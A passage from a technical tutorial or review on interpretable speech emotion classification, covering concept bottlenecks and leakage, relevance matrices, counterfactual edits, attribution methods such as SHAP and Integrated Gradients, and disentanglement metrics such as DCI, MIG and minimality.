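Suppose 60% of the recordings with high pitch and high loudness are angry and 40% are happy. A classifier that receives only these levels must give all of them the same answer, so its best choice is "angry", which is wrong 40% of the time. A better encoder cannot help, because the levels don't contain the information that separates the two groups. The highest accuracy possible from the levels is the share of all recordings that are classified correctly when each combination of levels is assigned its most common emotion. In the earlier invented table of 300 recordings, this ceiling was 43% for loudness alone.

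A model that exceeds the ceiling must be using information other than the levels. That information may be a leak, or it may be finer detail about the same factor. For example, a loudness coordinate that distinguishes −19 from −12 LKFS conveys more than the level "high", but it still conveys only loudness. Measuring leakage relative to the levels counts this harmless detail as leakage, so it is better to measure leakage relative to the original values.

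The remaining options are to add factors, accept lower accuracy or store the missing information separately. For future work, Almudévar and colleagues suggest adding a variable to the minimal bottleneck to hold whatever else is relevant to the task. The named variables could then hold only their own factors without the model losing accuracy. The extra variable is very similar to the free coordinates in their 2024 classifier. The main difference is that the 2024 loss pulls the free coordinates towards zero with the same weight as it pulls the named ones towards their codes, while the 2025 proposal does not specify a target for the extra variable. They have not reported results for this proposal.

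An extra, unnamed variable would reduce the pressure on the named coordinates to carry other information, but predictions would no longer depend on the named factors alone. In 2024, Almudévar and colleagues suggested comparing the named and unnamed parts of an embedding to see how much of a prediction the known factors determine, but any other information that leaks into the named part would inflate their share. Koh and colleagues note that an unnamed part also prevents anyone from changing one concept in isolation, because it still reflects the original input.

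### What speech bottlenecks let through

*A Concept-based approach to Voice Disorder Detection* (Ghia, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) builds a bottleneck on HuBERT, a pretrained speech model. It uses recordings of 385 Italian patients, 251 of whom had a voice disorder. A language model extracted the concepts from the doctors' written notes. HuBERT predicts nine concepts from the recording: four grades of dysphonia (impaired voice), double-toned voice, strain, roughness, breathiness and weakness. A threshold of 0.5 turns each prediction into a yes or a no. The classifier also receives five facts supplied by the patient, such as smoking and vocal fatigue.

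| Model | Accuracy on the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| HuBERT without concepts | 91.3% |
| Classifier given the true concepts | 90.5% |
| Hard bottleneck with predicted concepts | 87.8% |
| Concept embeddings | 87.3% |

The bottleneck lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. Using the true concepts instead of HuBERT's predictions, which were 84.4% accurate, reduced the drop to 0.8 points, so most of the loss came from mispredicted concepts. These differences are uncertain because accuracy varied by 2.5 to 4.1 points across the ten folds.

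The comparison has two further weaknesses. One of the concepts, "Dysphonia absent", nearly restates the diagnosis, so the high accuracy with true concepts is weak evidence that roughness or breathiness is enough to detect a disorder. The bottleneck also receives information from the patient's answers that the ordinary HuBERT model does not.

The language model had to mark most concepts as "no" if the doctor's notes did not mention them, so "no" can mean either that a symptom was absent or that nobody recorded it. Knab and colleagues describe this ambiguity as a general problem for concept bottlenecks.

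The thresholded version lets through only nine bits from the recording. The version with concept embeddings represents each concept as a vector of 16 numbers, so it can leak far more information, and it was no more accurate here. On MPI3D, concept embeddings retained 43.2% of the information about horizontal position, more than the ordinary network did, so there is little reason to choose them when the aim is a trustworthy explanation.

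*From Speech to Editable Concepts* (Zhang and Hain, 2026) replaces the embedding with text for predicting emotion. Separate programs transcribe the recording, estimate the speaker's age and sex, and measure the speaking rate and the level and variation of both pitch and intensity. Each measurement is placed in one of five bins, divided at quantiles of the training set. A language model then predicts the emotion from a prompt that lists these concepts.

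The next table shows results for one fine-tuned model, Qwen2.5-Omni, which can also process audio directly. The scores are F1, averaged so that every emotion counts equally.

| Corpus | Acoustic levels | Transcript | Both | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D (six emotions) | 42.2% | 11.3% | 44.5% | 78.7% |
| IEMOCAP (four emotions) | 45.2% | 70.3% | 75.0% | 82.7% |
| MELD (seven emotions) | 13.7% | 37.2% | 38.5% | 41.1% |

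In CREMA-D, actors speak the same twelve neutral sentences in every emotion, so only the voice reveals how they feel. The model scored 36.5 points lower with the five acoustic levels than with direct audio, which suggests that pitch, intensity and speaking rate omit much of what the voice conveys. Part of the gap may instead arise because sorting into levels discards detail and because fine-tuning on audio also adapted the model's audio encoder. Adding the speaker's age and sex raised the score by only one point.

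The bottleneck is much less restrictive than it looks, because it lets through the entire transcript. On IEMOCAP, the words alone scored 25 points higher than the acoustic levels. Any explanation of this system's predictions would have to include the words, which are much harder to summarise than a level such as "high loudness".

The IEMOCAP score for acoustic levels alone is also a rough guide to how well the factors in the 2024 emotion classifier could predict emotion. That classifier used only three of these five properties, with three levels each, and was 55.5% accurate for women. The IEMOCAP result is an F1 score for speakers of both sexes, so the two are not directly comparable. But they suggest that the 2024 classifier gets a good part of its accuracy from information beyond the measured levels.

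A bottleneck also doesn't guarantee that the classifier uses every concept it receives. Before fine-tuning, another of Zhang and Hain's models scored 27.9% on CREMA-D when given only the acoustic levels. Adding the transcript reduced the score to 5.9%, because the sentences are neutral and the model labelled most recordings neutral too. Fine-tuning corrected this.

Zhang and Hain then removed one acoustic concept at a time without retraining. On CREMA-D, this lowered the same model's score by 2.5 to 6.3 points, with the largest drop from removing speaking rate. On MELD, no removal changed the score by more than 0.3 points, but individual predictions still changed. Without the intensity level, 7% of the "happy" predictions on MELD became "neutral", while some "neutral" ones became "happy". A test of whether a classifier depends on a factor should therefore count changed predictions as well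 as compare accuracy.

**Depression and dysarthria.** In *An Audio Language Model-Based Voice Concept Bottleneck Framework for Interpretable Health Assessment*, Chen and Hirschberg (2026) used an audio language model to score properties of the voice from 1 to 5. They fine-tuned the model on clinicians' ratings of voice quality, such as breathiness and roughness, but never on diagnoses. A separate classifier based on small decision trees takes the mean and standard deviation of each score over a speaker's recordings.

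For depression, the model scored speaking behaviour, such as slow tempo and reduced pitch variation. The classifier was 86.2% accurate on 116 speakers, compared with 83.9% for an earlier neural network, a difference of about three speakers. Accuracy was 75.8% with the clinical voice-quality scores and 72.5% with the extended GeMAPS measurements.

For dysarthria, a disorder of speech muscle control, voice quality worked better than speaking behaviour. The system correctly classified 12 of 15 speakers as having dysarthria or not, the same number as a competing system based on a pretrained speech model. Among the eight speakers with dysarthria, it gave the correct severity for six, and the competing system did for five. These samples are too small to rank the methods.

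Training the scorer separately prevents the diagnosis from shaping the scores directly, but a score may still not measure the property it is named after. After fine-tuning, the voice-quality scores had an average correlation of only 0.52 with human ratings. Chen and Hirschberg report no such check for the speaking-behaviour scores, which gave the best result on depression. Before fine-tuning, the model scored overall severity most accurately, and they suspect that it was inferring impairment from how coherent the speech was. A scorer that processes the words can include information about them in a score labelled as a voice property.

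The means and standard deviations also carry more information than a scale from 1 to 5 suggests. The classifier can treat two speakers with average tempo scores of 3.2 and 3.4 differently, even though both scores round to 3.

*Weakly Supervised Phonological Features for Pathological Speech Analysis* (Thienpondt, Vanderreydt and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to relax a strict design. The network predicts speech sounds through 21 named features, such as "nasal" or "voiced", using a fixed table of which features each sound should have. During training, the researchers also let the network adjust the strength of the table's entries and predict sounds directly from its internal vectors. They then discard the direct route and give summaries of the 21 features to a separate classifier of speech disorders.

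That classifier was 75% accurate on 122 speakers. Removing the adjustable strengths from training lowered this to 70%, and removing the direct route lowered it to 69%. These drops amount to six or seven speakers, so the evidence is modest. Still, the design shows that an unrestricted route can help train the encoder even when the final classifier cannot use it.

### Choosing a design

The right strictness depends on how well the factors can predict the label and how well the encoder can recover the factors. You can measure both by training and testing four classifiers on the same folds.

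1. Train a small classifier on the measured factor codes alone, without any audio. Its accuracy estimates what the factors can support.
2. Train an encoder to predict the factor levels from the audio, round its outputs, and pass them to the same small classifier. This is the hard bottleneck.
3. Train the encoder with named and free coordinates.
4. Train the same encoder on the labels alone, as a reference.

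Here are three possible outcomes, with invented accuracies.

| Codes alone | Hard bottleneck | Named and free coordinates | Labels alone | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 83% | 85% | 85% | Use only the factors |
| 84% | 71% | 85% | 85% | Measure the factors directly or improve the encoder |
| 45% | 44% | 56% | 57% | Add factors or keep free coordinates |

In the first case, the factors contain nearly everything the classifier needs, so adding free coordinates would gain one point but make the explanation less complete. In the second, the factors are good enough, but the encoder often gets them wrong. The results of Ghia and colleagues resemble a milder version of this case. In the third, even a perfect encoder could not make the strict design accurate. Published results on emotion look most like this third case.

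For pitch and loudness, the classifier trained on codes alone can be the final model, because software can measure both factors in a new recording without an encoder to predict them. A hard bottleneck with a trained encoder is more useful for properties such as breathiness, which usually require a human listener. Koh and colleagues had the same reason to predict their concepts, such as bone spurs, which can't be detected in an X-ray with a formula.

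On a corpus with few speakers, the choice should rest only on differences that hold up within folds and across random seeds.

A further classifier with named coordinates but no free ones can check for leakage. Its output layer receives the coordinates' exact values. If it reaches 52% when the codes alone reach 45%, the extra seven points come from finer detail about the factors or from a leak. Training the small classifier on the original measurements instead of the levels helps to separate these explanations. If the small classifier then also reaches 52%, finer detail could account for the difference. If it stays near 45%, the named coordinates are probably leaking.

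The classifier on codes alone should come first, because it trains in seconds. Engineers can use it to try more factors, different cuts or finer levels before they train an encoder. If no understandable set of factors comes close to the reference accuracy, they will have to choose between a less accurate classifier and one whose predictions the named factors only partly explain.

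## Explaining a single prediction

When the output layer is linear, each logit is a sum of coordinates multiplied by their weights, so each product shows how much its coordinate contributed to the prediction. If some coordinates have names, such as "high loudness", their contributions give a partial explanation that people can understand.

### The relevance matrix

Almudévar and colleagues call this list of products the relevance matrix. The entry for coordinate j and class c is:

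relevance = value of coordinate j × output weight from coordinate j to class c

The emotion classifier distinguishes four emotions using 16 coordinates, so each recording has a 16 × 4 matrix of 64 entries. The output layer has no bias, so the entries for each emotion add up to exactly its logit. A bias would add one more row, with the same four numbers for every recording.

Here is the matrix for the recording with low pitch, medium pitch variation and high loudness, with invented values and weights for a fully trained classifier. The other 12 coordinates are zero.

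| Coordinate | Value | Weights (angry, happy, neutral, sad) | Angry | Happy | Neutral | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low pitch | 0.9 | 1, 0, 1, 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Medium pitch variation | 0.8 | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| High loudness | 1.2 | 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1 | 1.2 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| One free coordinate | 1.5 | 0.6, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
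| Logit | | | 3.4 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Probability | | | 90% | 3% | 2% | 5% |

The matrix explains only the last step, from embedding to logits. It does not show why the encoder gave high loudness a value of 1.2, or whether the recording was loud.

### Four published examples

Almudévar and colleagues show the matrices of four recordings. The classifier labelled one of them "neutral" with a probability of 0.68. Low pitch variation and low loudness raised the logits of both "neutral" and "sad", while medium median pitch, which was rare among sad training recordings, lowered the logit of "sad". For a recording that the classifier labelled "angry", high loudness and medium pitch variation contributed most.

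One recording seemed to be on the border between medium and high loudness, and the classifier labelled it "happy". High loudness raised the score for "angry", while medium loudness lowered the score for "angry" and raised the score for "happy". In a borderline case, readers have to add the loudness entries together, because any one alone would be misleading.

The last recording had low pitch variation and low loudness, which raised the scores for both "neutral" and "sad". Coordinate 10, which is free, contributed strongly to the choice of "sad" over "neutral". In all four matrices, this coordinate had similar entries for "neutral" and "happy", and similar entries for "angry" and "sad". Almudévar and colleagues therefore suspect that it tracks whether an emotion is positive or negative.

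The agreement between the four matrices is weaker evidence than it seems, because a coordinate's entries in every matrix are its value multiplied by the same four weights. Their pattern across emotions can therefore change only in size and sign. A better test would compare coordinate 10 with listeners' ratings of how positive each recording sounds.

### What an entry means for the probabilities

A positive entry adds to an emotion's logit, although Almudévar and colleagues describe it as adding probability. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all four entries of one coordinate would leave every probability unchanged.

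*Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2018) proves that, in any model that adds up separate contributions and applies softmax, different contributions can produce the same predictions. The paper plots one variable's contributions to three classes in six toy models. All three curves rise in one model and fall in another, yet all six models make identical predictions.

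In the example, low pitch has an entry of 0.9 for "angry". This does not favour anger over the other emotions as a group, because the average of low pitch's four entries is also 0.9. Centring removes such offsets by subtracting each row's average from its entries.

| Coordinate | Angry | Happy | Neutral | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low pitch | 0 | −0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Medium pitch variation | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
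| High loudness | 1.2 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| One free coordinate | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.3 | 0.3 |

The offsets carry no information about the data. Plain gradient descent without weight decay never changes the sum of a coordinate's weights over the classes, so the random starting weights determine each offset.

Even after centring, a positive entry does not guarantee that the factor made the emotion more probable. High loudness has an entry of 0.6 for "happy", yet setting that coordinate to zero raises the probability of "happy" from 3.3% to 3.7%, because "angry" loses even more support. Zhang and colleagues address this by choosing the offsets so that each curve rises or falls with the average probability of its class.

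A single prediction is easier to explain by comparing two emotions, because any offset cancels out. High loudness adds 1.2 − (−1.2) = 2.4 to the log-odds of "angry" against "sad", which multiplies the odds by e^2.4, or about 11. This factor does not depend on the other coordinates. *Additive Logistic Models as Interpretable Likelihood-Ratio Scores for AUC-Based Classification* (2015) presents this property as the reason additive models are interpretable.

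The paper also notes that additive models cannot represent interactions. If high pitch suggested anger in loud voices but happiness in quiet ones, no weights on separate pitch and loudness coordinates could express that. The encoder would have to put the combination in a free coordinate or distort a named one.

### Comparing pitch with loudness

Because one-hot codes sum to 1, adding a constant to every pitch weight and subtracting it from every loudness weight changes no logit, but it changes which factor seems to matter more. The next table shows this for "angry" against "sad", assuming exact codes. The second column uses a constant of 1.5.

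| | Original weights | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Low pitch | −1 | 0.5 |
| High loudness | 2 | 0.5 |
| Low pitch and high loudness together | 1 | 1 |
| Low loudness | −2 | −3.5 |
| High loudness minus low loudness | 4 | 4 |

With the original weights, loudness favours anger and pitch favours sadness. After the move, both seem to favour anger equally, although the classifier makes exactly the same predictions, so "loudness mattered more than pitch" is not a well-grounded explanation. The difference between high and low loudness is 4 in both columns, which does support the explanation that high rather than low loudness favoured anger.

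Each factor's total needs a reference point, such as the average recording. If medium loudness has a weight difference of 0 and the three levels are equally common, the average contribution of loudness is 0, and high loudness is 2 above that average. After the move, the average is −1.5 and high loudness is at 0.5, still 2 above the average.

### How much comes from the free coordinates

The free coordinates may contain most of the evidence for a prediction, so an explanation should report their share. *Speaker Disentanglement of Speech Pre-trained Models via Interpretability* (Li, Zhu and Li, 2025) calculates the share of one block of coordinates by dividing the sum of its absolute contributions by the sum for all coordinates. Here is that share for the example.

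| Coordinate | Angry against sad | Angry against happy |
|---|---|---|
| Low pitch | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| Medium pitch variation | 0.8 | 0 |
| High loudness | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| One free coordinate | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Total | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Free share of the absolute contributions | 13% | 55% |

The classifier chose "angry" over "sad" mainly because of loudness, but it chose "angry" over "happy" mainly because of an unnamed coordinate. Real classifiers may well behave like this, since anger and happiness both tend to raise pitch and loudness. Reporting only the 13% would make the prediction seem better explained than it is.

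A sum of absolute values also counts contributions that cancel. Two free coordinates that contribute 3 and −3 add 6 to the free total but have no net effect, so it helps to report the net contribution as well.

A block with a low share may still contain a lot of information. Li, Zhu and Li trained a classifier to identify speakers from two embeddings joined together, one meant to represent the content of speech and the other the speaker. The content embedding's share was 18.8% when it came from one layer of HuBERT and 5.5% when it came from ContentVec, a model trained to remove speaker information. But the classifier already had an embedding designed to identify speakers, so it may have made little use of speaker information in the content embedding because that information was redundant.

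*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) proposes a score for a whole test set, the Sidechannel Independence Score. It is the percentage of inputs whose predicted label stays the same when the unnamed part no longer depends on the input. A simple version for the emotion classifier replaces the free coordinates with their training averages. If those averages are zero, the probability of "angry" in the example falls from 90% to 72%. The label stays the same, so this recording counts as independent of the free coordinates.

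Debot and Marra give a score of 60% on 1,000 test examples a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%. That is too narrow, since the inequality they cite gives about 56% to 64%. They report that existing models with an unnamed part relied heavily on it when trained only for accuracy. Adding a penalty for that reliance to the training loss reduced it substantially.

### Changing a level and recomputing

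A counterfactual explanation describes how the prediction would change if one thing about the recording were different. With named coordinates, computing one takes only a few multiplications. For example, we can find the prediction for a quiet voice by setting the high-loudness coordinate to 0 and the low-loudness coordinate to 1, then recomputing the logits. If the weights for low loudness are −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1, the probability of "angry" falls from 90% to 16%, and "sad" rises from 5% to 72%.

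The new value should be one that the encoder actually produces. If quiet recordings typically get 0.6 on the low-loudness coordinate, setting it to 1 exaggerates the effect. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) avoids this by setting an edited concept to the 5th or 95th percentile of the model's predictions on the training data.

Leakage can make the answer misleading, because the high-loudness coordinate may contain information about anger other than loudness. Suppose 0.4 of its value of 1.2 comes from another sign of anger that would still be present if the speaker were quieter. Setting the coordinate to 0 removes that evidence too, so the edit exaggerates the effect of loudness.

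A free coordinate may instead contain information about loudness. If that coordinate should fall by 0.8 for a quieter voice, for example, the edit still leaves it unchanged. Marcou and colleagues describe this problem in models that combine named concepts with unnamed variables.

| | Angry | Happy | Neutral | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recording | 90% | 3% | 2% | 5% |
| High loudness changed to low | 16% | 2% | 10% | 72% |
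| Same edit, keeping the leaked evidence of anger | 29% | 3% | 10% | 59% |
| Same edit, lowering the free coordinate by 0.8 | 12% | 3% | 13% | 72% |

Marcou and colleagues address this by learning how the named and unnamed variables vary together. When someone edits a concept, their model shifts each unnamed variable by the amount its correlation with the concept predicts. During training, they also penalise wrong predictions made after every concept has been set to its true value. They report that accuracy improved on image sets with incomplete concepts and that correcting the concepts remained effective.

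For emotional speech, this solution could describe a typical quiet recording instead of a quieter version of the one being explained. Angry people tend to be loud, so a free coordinate that tracks anger will correlate with loudness. Shifting that coordinate along with loudness would remove evidence of anger that has nothing to do with volume.

A more direct check is to edit the sound and run the encoder again. *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features* (Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues, 2023) does this for properties such as prosody and background noise. All the coordinates can then change, including the free ones. If turning the volume down barely changes the prediction but editing the loudness coordinate reverses it, that coordinate probably contains something other than level, such as vocal effort.

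### Attribution without named coordinates

Most speech models have no named coordinates, but several common attribution methods can still explain their predictions in terms of words, short stretches of time or patches of the spectrogram.

The simplest method is occlusion, which masks one part of the input at a time and records how much the probability of the predicted class falls. It can miss redundant evidence. If either of two shouted words is enough for the label "angry", masking just one has little effect.

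LIME masks many random combinations of parts and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which parts were present, and the linear model's weights are the attributions. Zhang and colleagues note that these weights have the same problem with arbitrary offsets when someone compares several classes.

SHAP is based on Shapley values, which average a part's effect over every order in which the parts could be added. Suppose a model gives "angry" a probability of 0.25 with both halves of a recording masked, 0.45 with only the first half, 0.35 with only the second and 0.85 with both. The first half adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.35. The second half adds 0.10 or 0.40, so its value is 0.25. The two values add up to the total rise of 0.60. The number of combinations doubles with each additional part, so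 practical versions approximate the values.

Gradient methods measure how sensitive a class's score is to a small change in each input value. Integrated Gradients averages these gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline, such as silence, to the real input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the input and the baseline. Grad-CAM uses gradients to combine a network's internal feature maps into one coarse map of relevance. Relevance propagation passes the class's score backwards through the network, dividing it at each layer according to how much each unit contributed.

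For a linear output layer with a baseline of zero, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and the basic form of relevance propagation all reduce to multiplying each value by its weight, which gives the relevance matrix. Engineers can therefore compute this matrix for any classifier with a linear output layer. Training the classifier towards factor codes gives the rows their names.

### Choosing the parts of the input

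In *Explainability for Speech Models*, Fucci, Savoldi and colleagues (2024) argue that an attribution is only as informative as the input features it refers to. A waveform shows time clearly but frequency poorly, so attributions over a waveform cannot show which frequencies mattered. A spectrogram shows both, though it takes some expertise to interpret. They recommend computing attributions for the smallest available units, then adding them up over words or phonemes if a simpler explanation is needed.

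In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same speech model with nine random seeds. The resulting models identified gender, speaker and the intent of spoken commands with at least 99% accuracy. The researchers then compared the most relevant 20% of each recording between pairs of models.

For most tasks, the overlap was below 50% even with Integrated Gradients, the most reliable method. LIME was barely better than chance when it masked very short stretches of audio. Adding up fine-grained scores over words did not help, but masking whole words did for tasks that depend on specific words. For the gender and speaker tasks, no method was consistently reliable.

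Some of the disagreement may be real, because equally accurate models can use different cues. The cues for emotion, like those for gender and speaker identity, are often spread over the whole recording, so fine-grained maps for emotion may be unreliable too.

Named coordinates have an advantage here because the ninth coordinate is trained to represent high loudness whatever the seed. Almudévar and colleagues do not report whether the entries stay similar across seeds, but this would be easy to check with centred entries.

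*SPES* (2024) explains transcriptions by masking patches of the spectrogram. Larger patches also did better than smaller ones in one comparison, scoring 79.7 against 75.2 on a test that removes the highest-ranked patches from English speech.

### Testing whether the model uses the highlighted parts

An attribution is faithful if it highlights what the model's output depends on. Matching human expectations is not enough to show that it is faithful. *What Did the MLLM Hear?* (2026), which maps the evidence behind individual words in the output of audio language models, warns that highlighting the right moment does not prove that the model relied on it.

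Deletion, a common test, removes the highest-ranked parts of the recording first and checks whether the output changes quickly. Insertion starts from a masked recording and adds those parts back. *Listening with Attention* (2026) applies both to speech recognition and treats the results as supporting evidence, not proof that the highlighted audio is sufficient.

An explanation can pass one such test and fail another. *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026) tested Shapley attributions on 728 utterances. Deleting the top-ranked parts lowered the probability of the predicted class much faster than deleting random parts, with a score of 0.137 compared with 0.024. But keeping only the top-ranked parts moved the model's estimate of sentiment strength further from the original than keeping random parts did. The attributions summed almost exactly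 to the model's output, so a correct sum doesn't guarantee that the top-ranked parts are enough to reproduce a prediction, and the same caution applies to the relevance matrix.

*What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (Staněk, Jirmusová et al., 2026) used Integrated Gradients to explain three detectors of fake speech. Researchers listened to the parts this method highlighted in 100 recordings and described what they heard. The AASIST detector seemed to focus on silence and background noise, CA-MHFA on individual speech sounds, and SLS on word boundaries and the overall spectrum.

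They then masked some of these cues in the full test set. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of real recordings it flags as fake.

| | AASIST | CA-MHFA | SLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rate, original | 4.1% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Equal error rate, silence masked | 5.1% | 5.3% | 4.5% |
| Equal error rate, loud speech sounds masked | 17.8% | 5.2% | 4.0% |
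| Fakes accepted at the original threshold, silence masked | 100.0% | 5.5% | 47.0% |

Masking silence made AASIST accept nearly every fake. Staněk and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model relies on silence, but the masking also added evidence that the recording was real, because it replaced most of each silent frame's representation with that of average genuine silence. With a new threshold, AASIST could still separate fakes from real speech almost as well as before. It can evidently detect fakes without silence, although silence clearly has a strong effect on its scores.

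The result for CA-MHFA is harder to reconcile with its attributions. The model seemed to rely on speech sounds, yet masking the loud ones made no difference. Staněk and colleagues suggest that it switched to using other consonants and word boundaries. It was particularly sensitive to sounds such as "s", which are usually quieter than vowels, so the masking may have missed many of them.

### Why a highlighted region does not say that pitch was high

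An attribution map might highlight a vowel in a recording labelled "angry". The map does not show whether the model used the vowel's pitch, its loudness, its voice quality or the word it belongs to, or whether a property such as pitch was high or low. Even if the map highlights a low-frequency band, the model could have used the band's energy instead of the pitch.

Nasr, Ren and Johnson (2025), in *Beyond saliency*, try to fill this gap by measuring the sound inside the highlighted regions. Their emotion classifier, trained on CREMA-D, was 63% accurate. They took the five most relevant 0.15-second windows of each recording. For correctly classified angry recordings, the average loudness in these windows was about ten times that for sad ones.

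More surprisingly, the windows highlighted in angry speech were louder than the recording as a whole but 2.55 semitones lower in pitch. On average, then, the model was not highlighting the high-pitched parts of an angry voice.

The pitch figures need caution. The average for sad speech was 3.8 semitones above 27.5 Hz, or about 34 Hz, which is far below a normal speaking voice, probably because unvoiced frames counted as zero. If so, the lower "pitch" in angry windows could mean that those windows contained more unvoiced sound.

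Better measurements would still describe only what was in the region. Nasr and colleagues check whether the explanations are plausible by comparing the measurements with what is known about emotional speech. To find out whether the model used pitch, someone would have to change the pitch of the region, keep everything else as similar as possible, and see whether the prediction changes.

Audio language models can also give reasons for a prediction in words, but Tsangko and colleagues note that it remains unclear whether these models use the cues they are given or only describe them afterwards.

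### Locating evidence in time

Named coordinates summarise the whole recording, so they can't show when something happened. If a speaker shouts one word in an otherwise calm sentence, the high-loudness coordinate may be active, but the relevance matrix does not identify the word. Attribution can locate it. *Why Do You Say It Like That?* (2026), for example, averages Grad-CAM scores over each phoneme to show which sounds led a detector to classify speech as real or fake.

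Attribution methods also require no retraining. LIME and occlusion need only the model's outputs, while gradients and relevance propagation need access to its internals. All of them can identify evidence that is not among the named acoustic factors.

Applying an attribution method to a named coordinate instead of a class combines the two approaches. For example, the relevance matrix might show that high loudness contributed most to "angry". Integrated Gradients could then show which moments raised the high-loudness coordinate. If those moments coincide with a slamming door, the main contribution to "angry" came from the door rather than the speaker's voice.

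## Testing whether the embedding is disentangled

The rows of a relevance matrix are named after the training targets. If training failed to put loudness into the loudness coordinates, their rows would keep that name and the matrix would look just as tidy. Accuracy doesn't reveal this either, because a network that mixes pitch and loudness can make the same predictions as one that separates them. Even a coordinate that predicts its own factor perfectly may contain other information, as the leaks in concept bottlenecks showed. To find out what the coordinates contain, engineers have to compare them with measured factors on recordings outside the training set.

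### Three requirements and two common scores

Almudévar and Ortega trace the usual requirements to two papers from 2018, which proposed the same three under different names:

- **Modularity:** each coordinate holds at most one factor.
- **Compactness:** each factor is in only one coordinate.
- **Explicitness:** the embedding as a whole keeps all the information about the factors.

DCI, short for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, gives one score for each requirement, in that order. To compute it, you train a separate model to predict each factor from all the coordinates and record how much the model relies on each one. Kuhlmann and colleagues give this formula for one coordinate:

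modularity = 1 + Σ p × log_K p

Here K is the number of factors, and p is the share of the coordinate's total importance that belongs to each factor. If 90% of a coordinate's importance is for loudness and 10% is for pitch, its modularity is 1 + 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = 0.53. An even split gives 0. Compactness uses the same formula, but p is the share of one factor's importance that belongs to each coordinate. Explicitness is how well the models predict the factors.

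The mutual information gap (MIG) needs no trained model. Mutual information, I(Z;Y), is the number of bits by which knowing Z reduces the uncertainty about Y, and entropy, H(Y), is the total uncertainty about Y. For each factor, MIG is the difference in mutual information between the two coordinates most informative about that factor, divided by the factor's entropy. A score of 1 means one coordinate fully determines the factor and no other coordinate has any information about it.

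MIG and DCI compactness both need adjusting for one-hot codes. Suppose an embedding reproduces the loudness code exactly and the three levels are equally common. Loudness then has 1.58 bits of entropy, and each of its three coordinates carries 0.92 bits of information about it. Because the coordinates tie, MIG is zero, the worst possible score, even though the embedding is perfect. Compactness is also low, because predicting the level takes at least two coordinates. Both scores should therefore treat the three loudness coordinates as one block. For DCI, this means summing their importances before applying the formula.

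### Why correlated factors mislead these scores

Angry speech tends to be both loud and high-pitched, so a coordinate that encodes only loudness will still help predict pitch. Suppose pitch and loudness are each either low or high, with both levels equally common, and the two match in 80% of recordings. If one coordinate holds exactly the loudness level and another exactly the pitch level, you could guess pitch from the loudness coordinate with 80% accuracy, which amounts to 0.28 bits of information. MIG is then 0.72 instead of 1, even though the embedding separates the two factors perfectly.

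The effect on DCI depends on the trained models. If the pitch coordinate were perfect, a model that predicts pitch would gain nothing from the loudness coordinate. But real coordinates are noisy, so loudness can provide extra evidence about pitch. The model then gives the loudness coordinate some importance for pitch, which lowers that coordinate's modularity even if it encodes only loudness.

### Minimality and sufficiency

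Almudévar and Ortega require that a loudness coordinate add no information about pitch once the true loudness is known, rather than that it contain none at all. The perfect coordinate in the example passes, because all its information about pitch comes from loudness itself. They require the same for nuisances such as microphone hiss. They also require that, once the loudness coordinate is known, neither the other coordinates nor the recording add any information about loudness.

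They prove that two properties cover all of this. A coordinate Z is minimal if it contains only information about its factor Y, and sufficient if it contains all the information about Y that the recording X holds. The scores are:

minimality = I(Z;Y) ÷ I(Z;X)

sufficiency = I(Z;Y) ÷ I(Y;X)

The denominator of minimality counts everything in the coordinate, including hiss that nobody has measured.

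Almudévar and Ortega estimate these quantities by sorting the coordinate's values into bins and counting how often each bin occurs with each factor level. If the encoder adds no noise, the recording determines the coordinate, so I(Z;X) is the entropy of the binned coordinate. Likewise, I(Y;X) is the entropy of the factor if the recording determines the factor. It does not determine speaker-normalised pitch, which also depends on the speaker's other recordings.

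Suppose a binned loudness coordinate has 2 bits of entropy, the loudness level has 1.58 bits, and their mutual information is 1.2 bits. Minimality is 1.2 ÷ 2 = 0.60 and sufficiency is 1.2 ÷ 1.58 = 0.76. The coordinate has 0.8 bits that the loudness level does not explain, and it lacks 0.38 bits of the information in the level.

Those 0.8 bits may not be a leak, because the score also penalises the coordinate for carrying finer detail about loudness than the three levels capture. With 20 equally full bins, a coordinate has 4.32 bits of entropy, so its minimality for three equally common levels can't exceed 1.58 ÷ 4.32 = 0.37. Scoring the coordinate against the original measurement in LKFS avoids this penalty, but the measurement must then be binned too, and small samples inflate the result. With 560 recordings (about a fifth of the women's recordings in the four-emotion version of IEMOCAP)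 and 20 bins for each variable, a coordinate of random numbers would appear to share about half a bit with loudness. Using eight bins for each would reduce this to about 0.06 bits. Repeating the calculation with the loudness values shuffled among the recordings shows how large the inflation is.

For an overall score, Almudévar and Ortega match each coordinate with the factor that gives it the highest minimality, then average over the coordinates. This makes sense when the coordinates have no names, but it would give a perfect score to a "loudness" coordinate that held only pitch. In an embedding with named coordinates, each named block should count only for its intended factor, and the free coordinates should not count, because they are meant to hold other things.

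### Tests on constructed data and images

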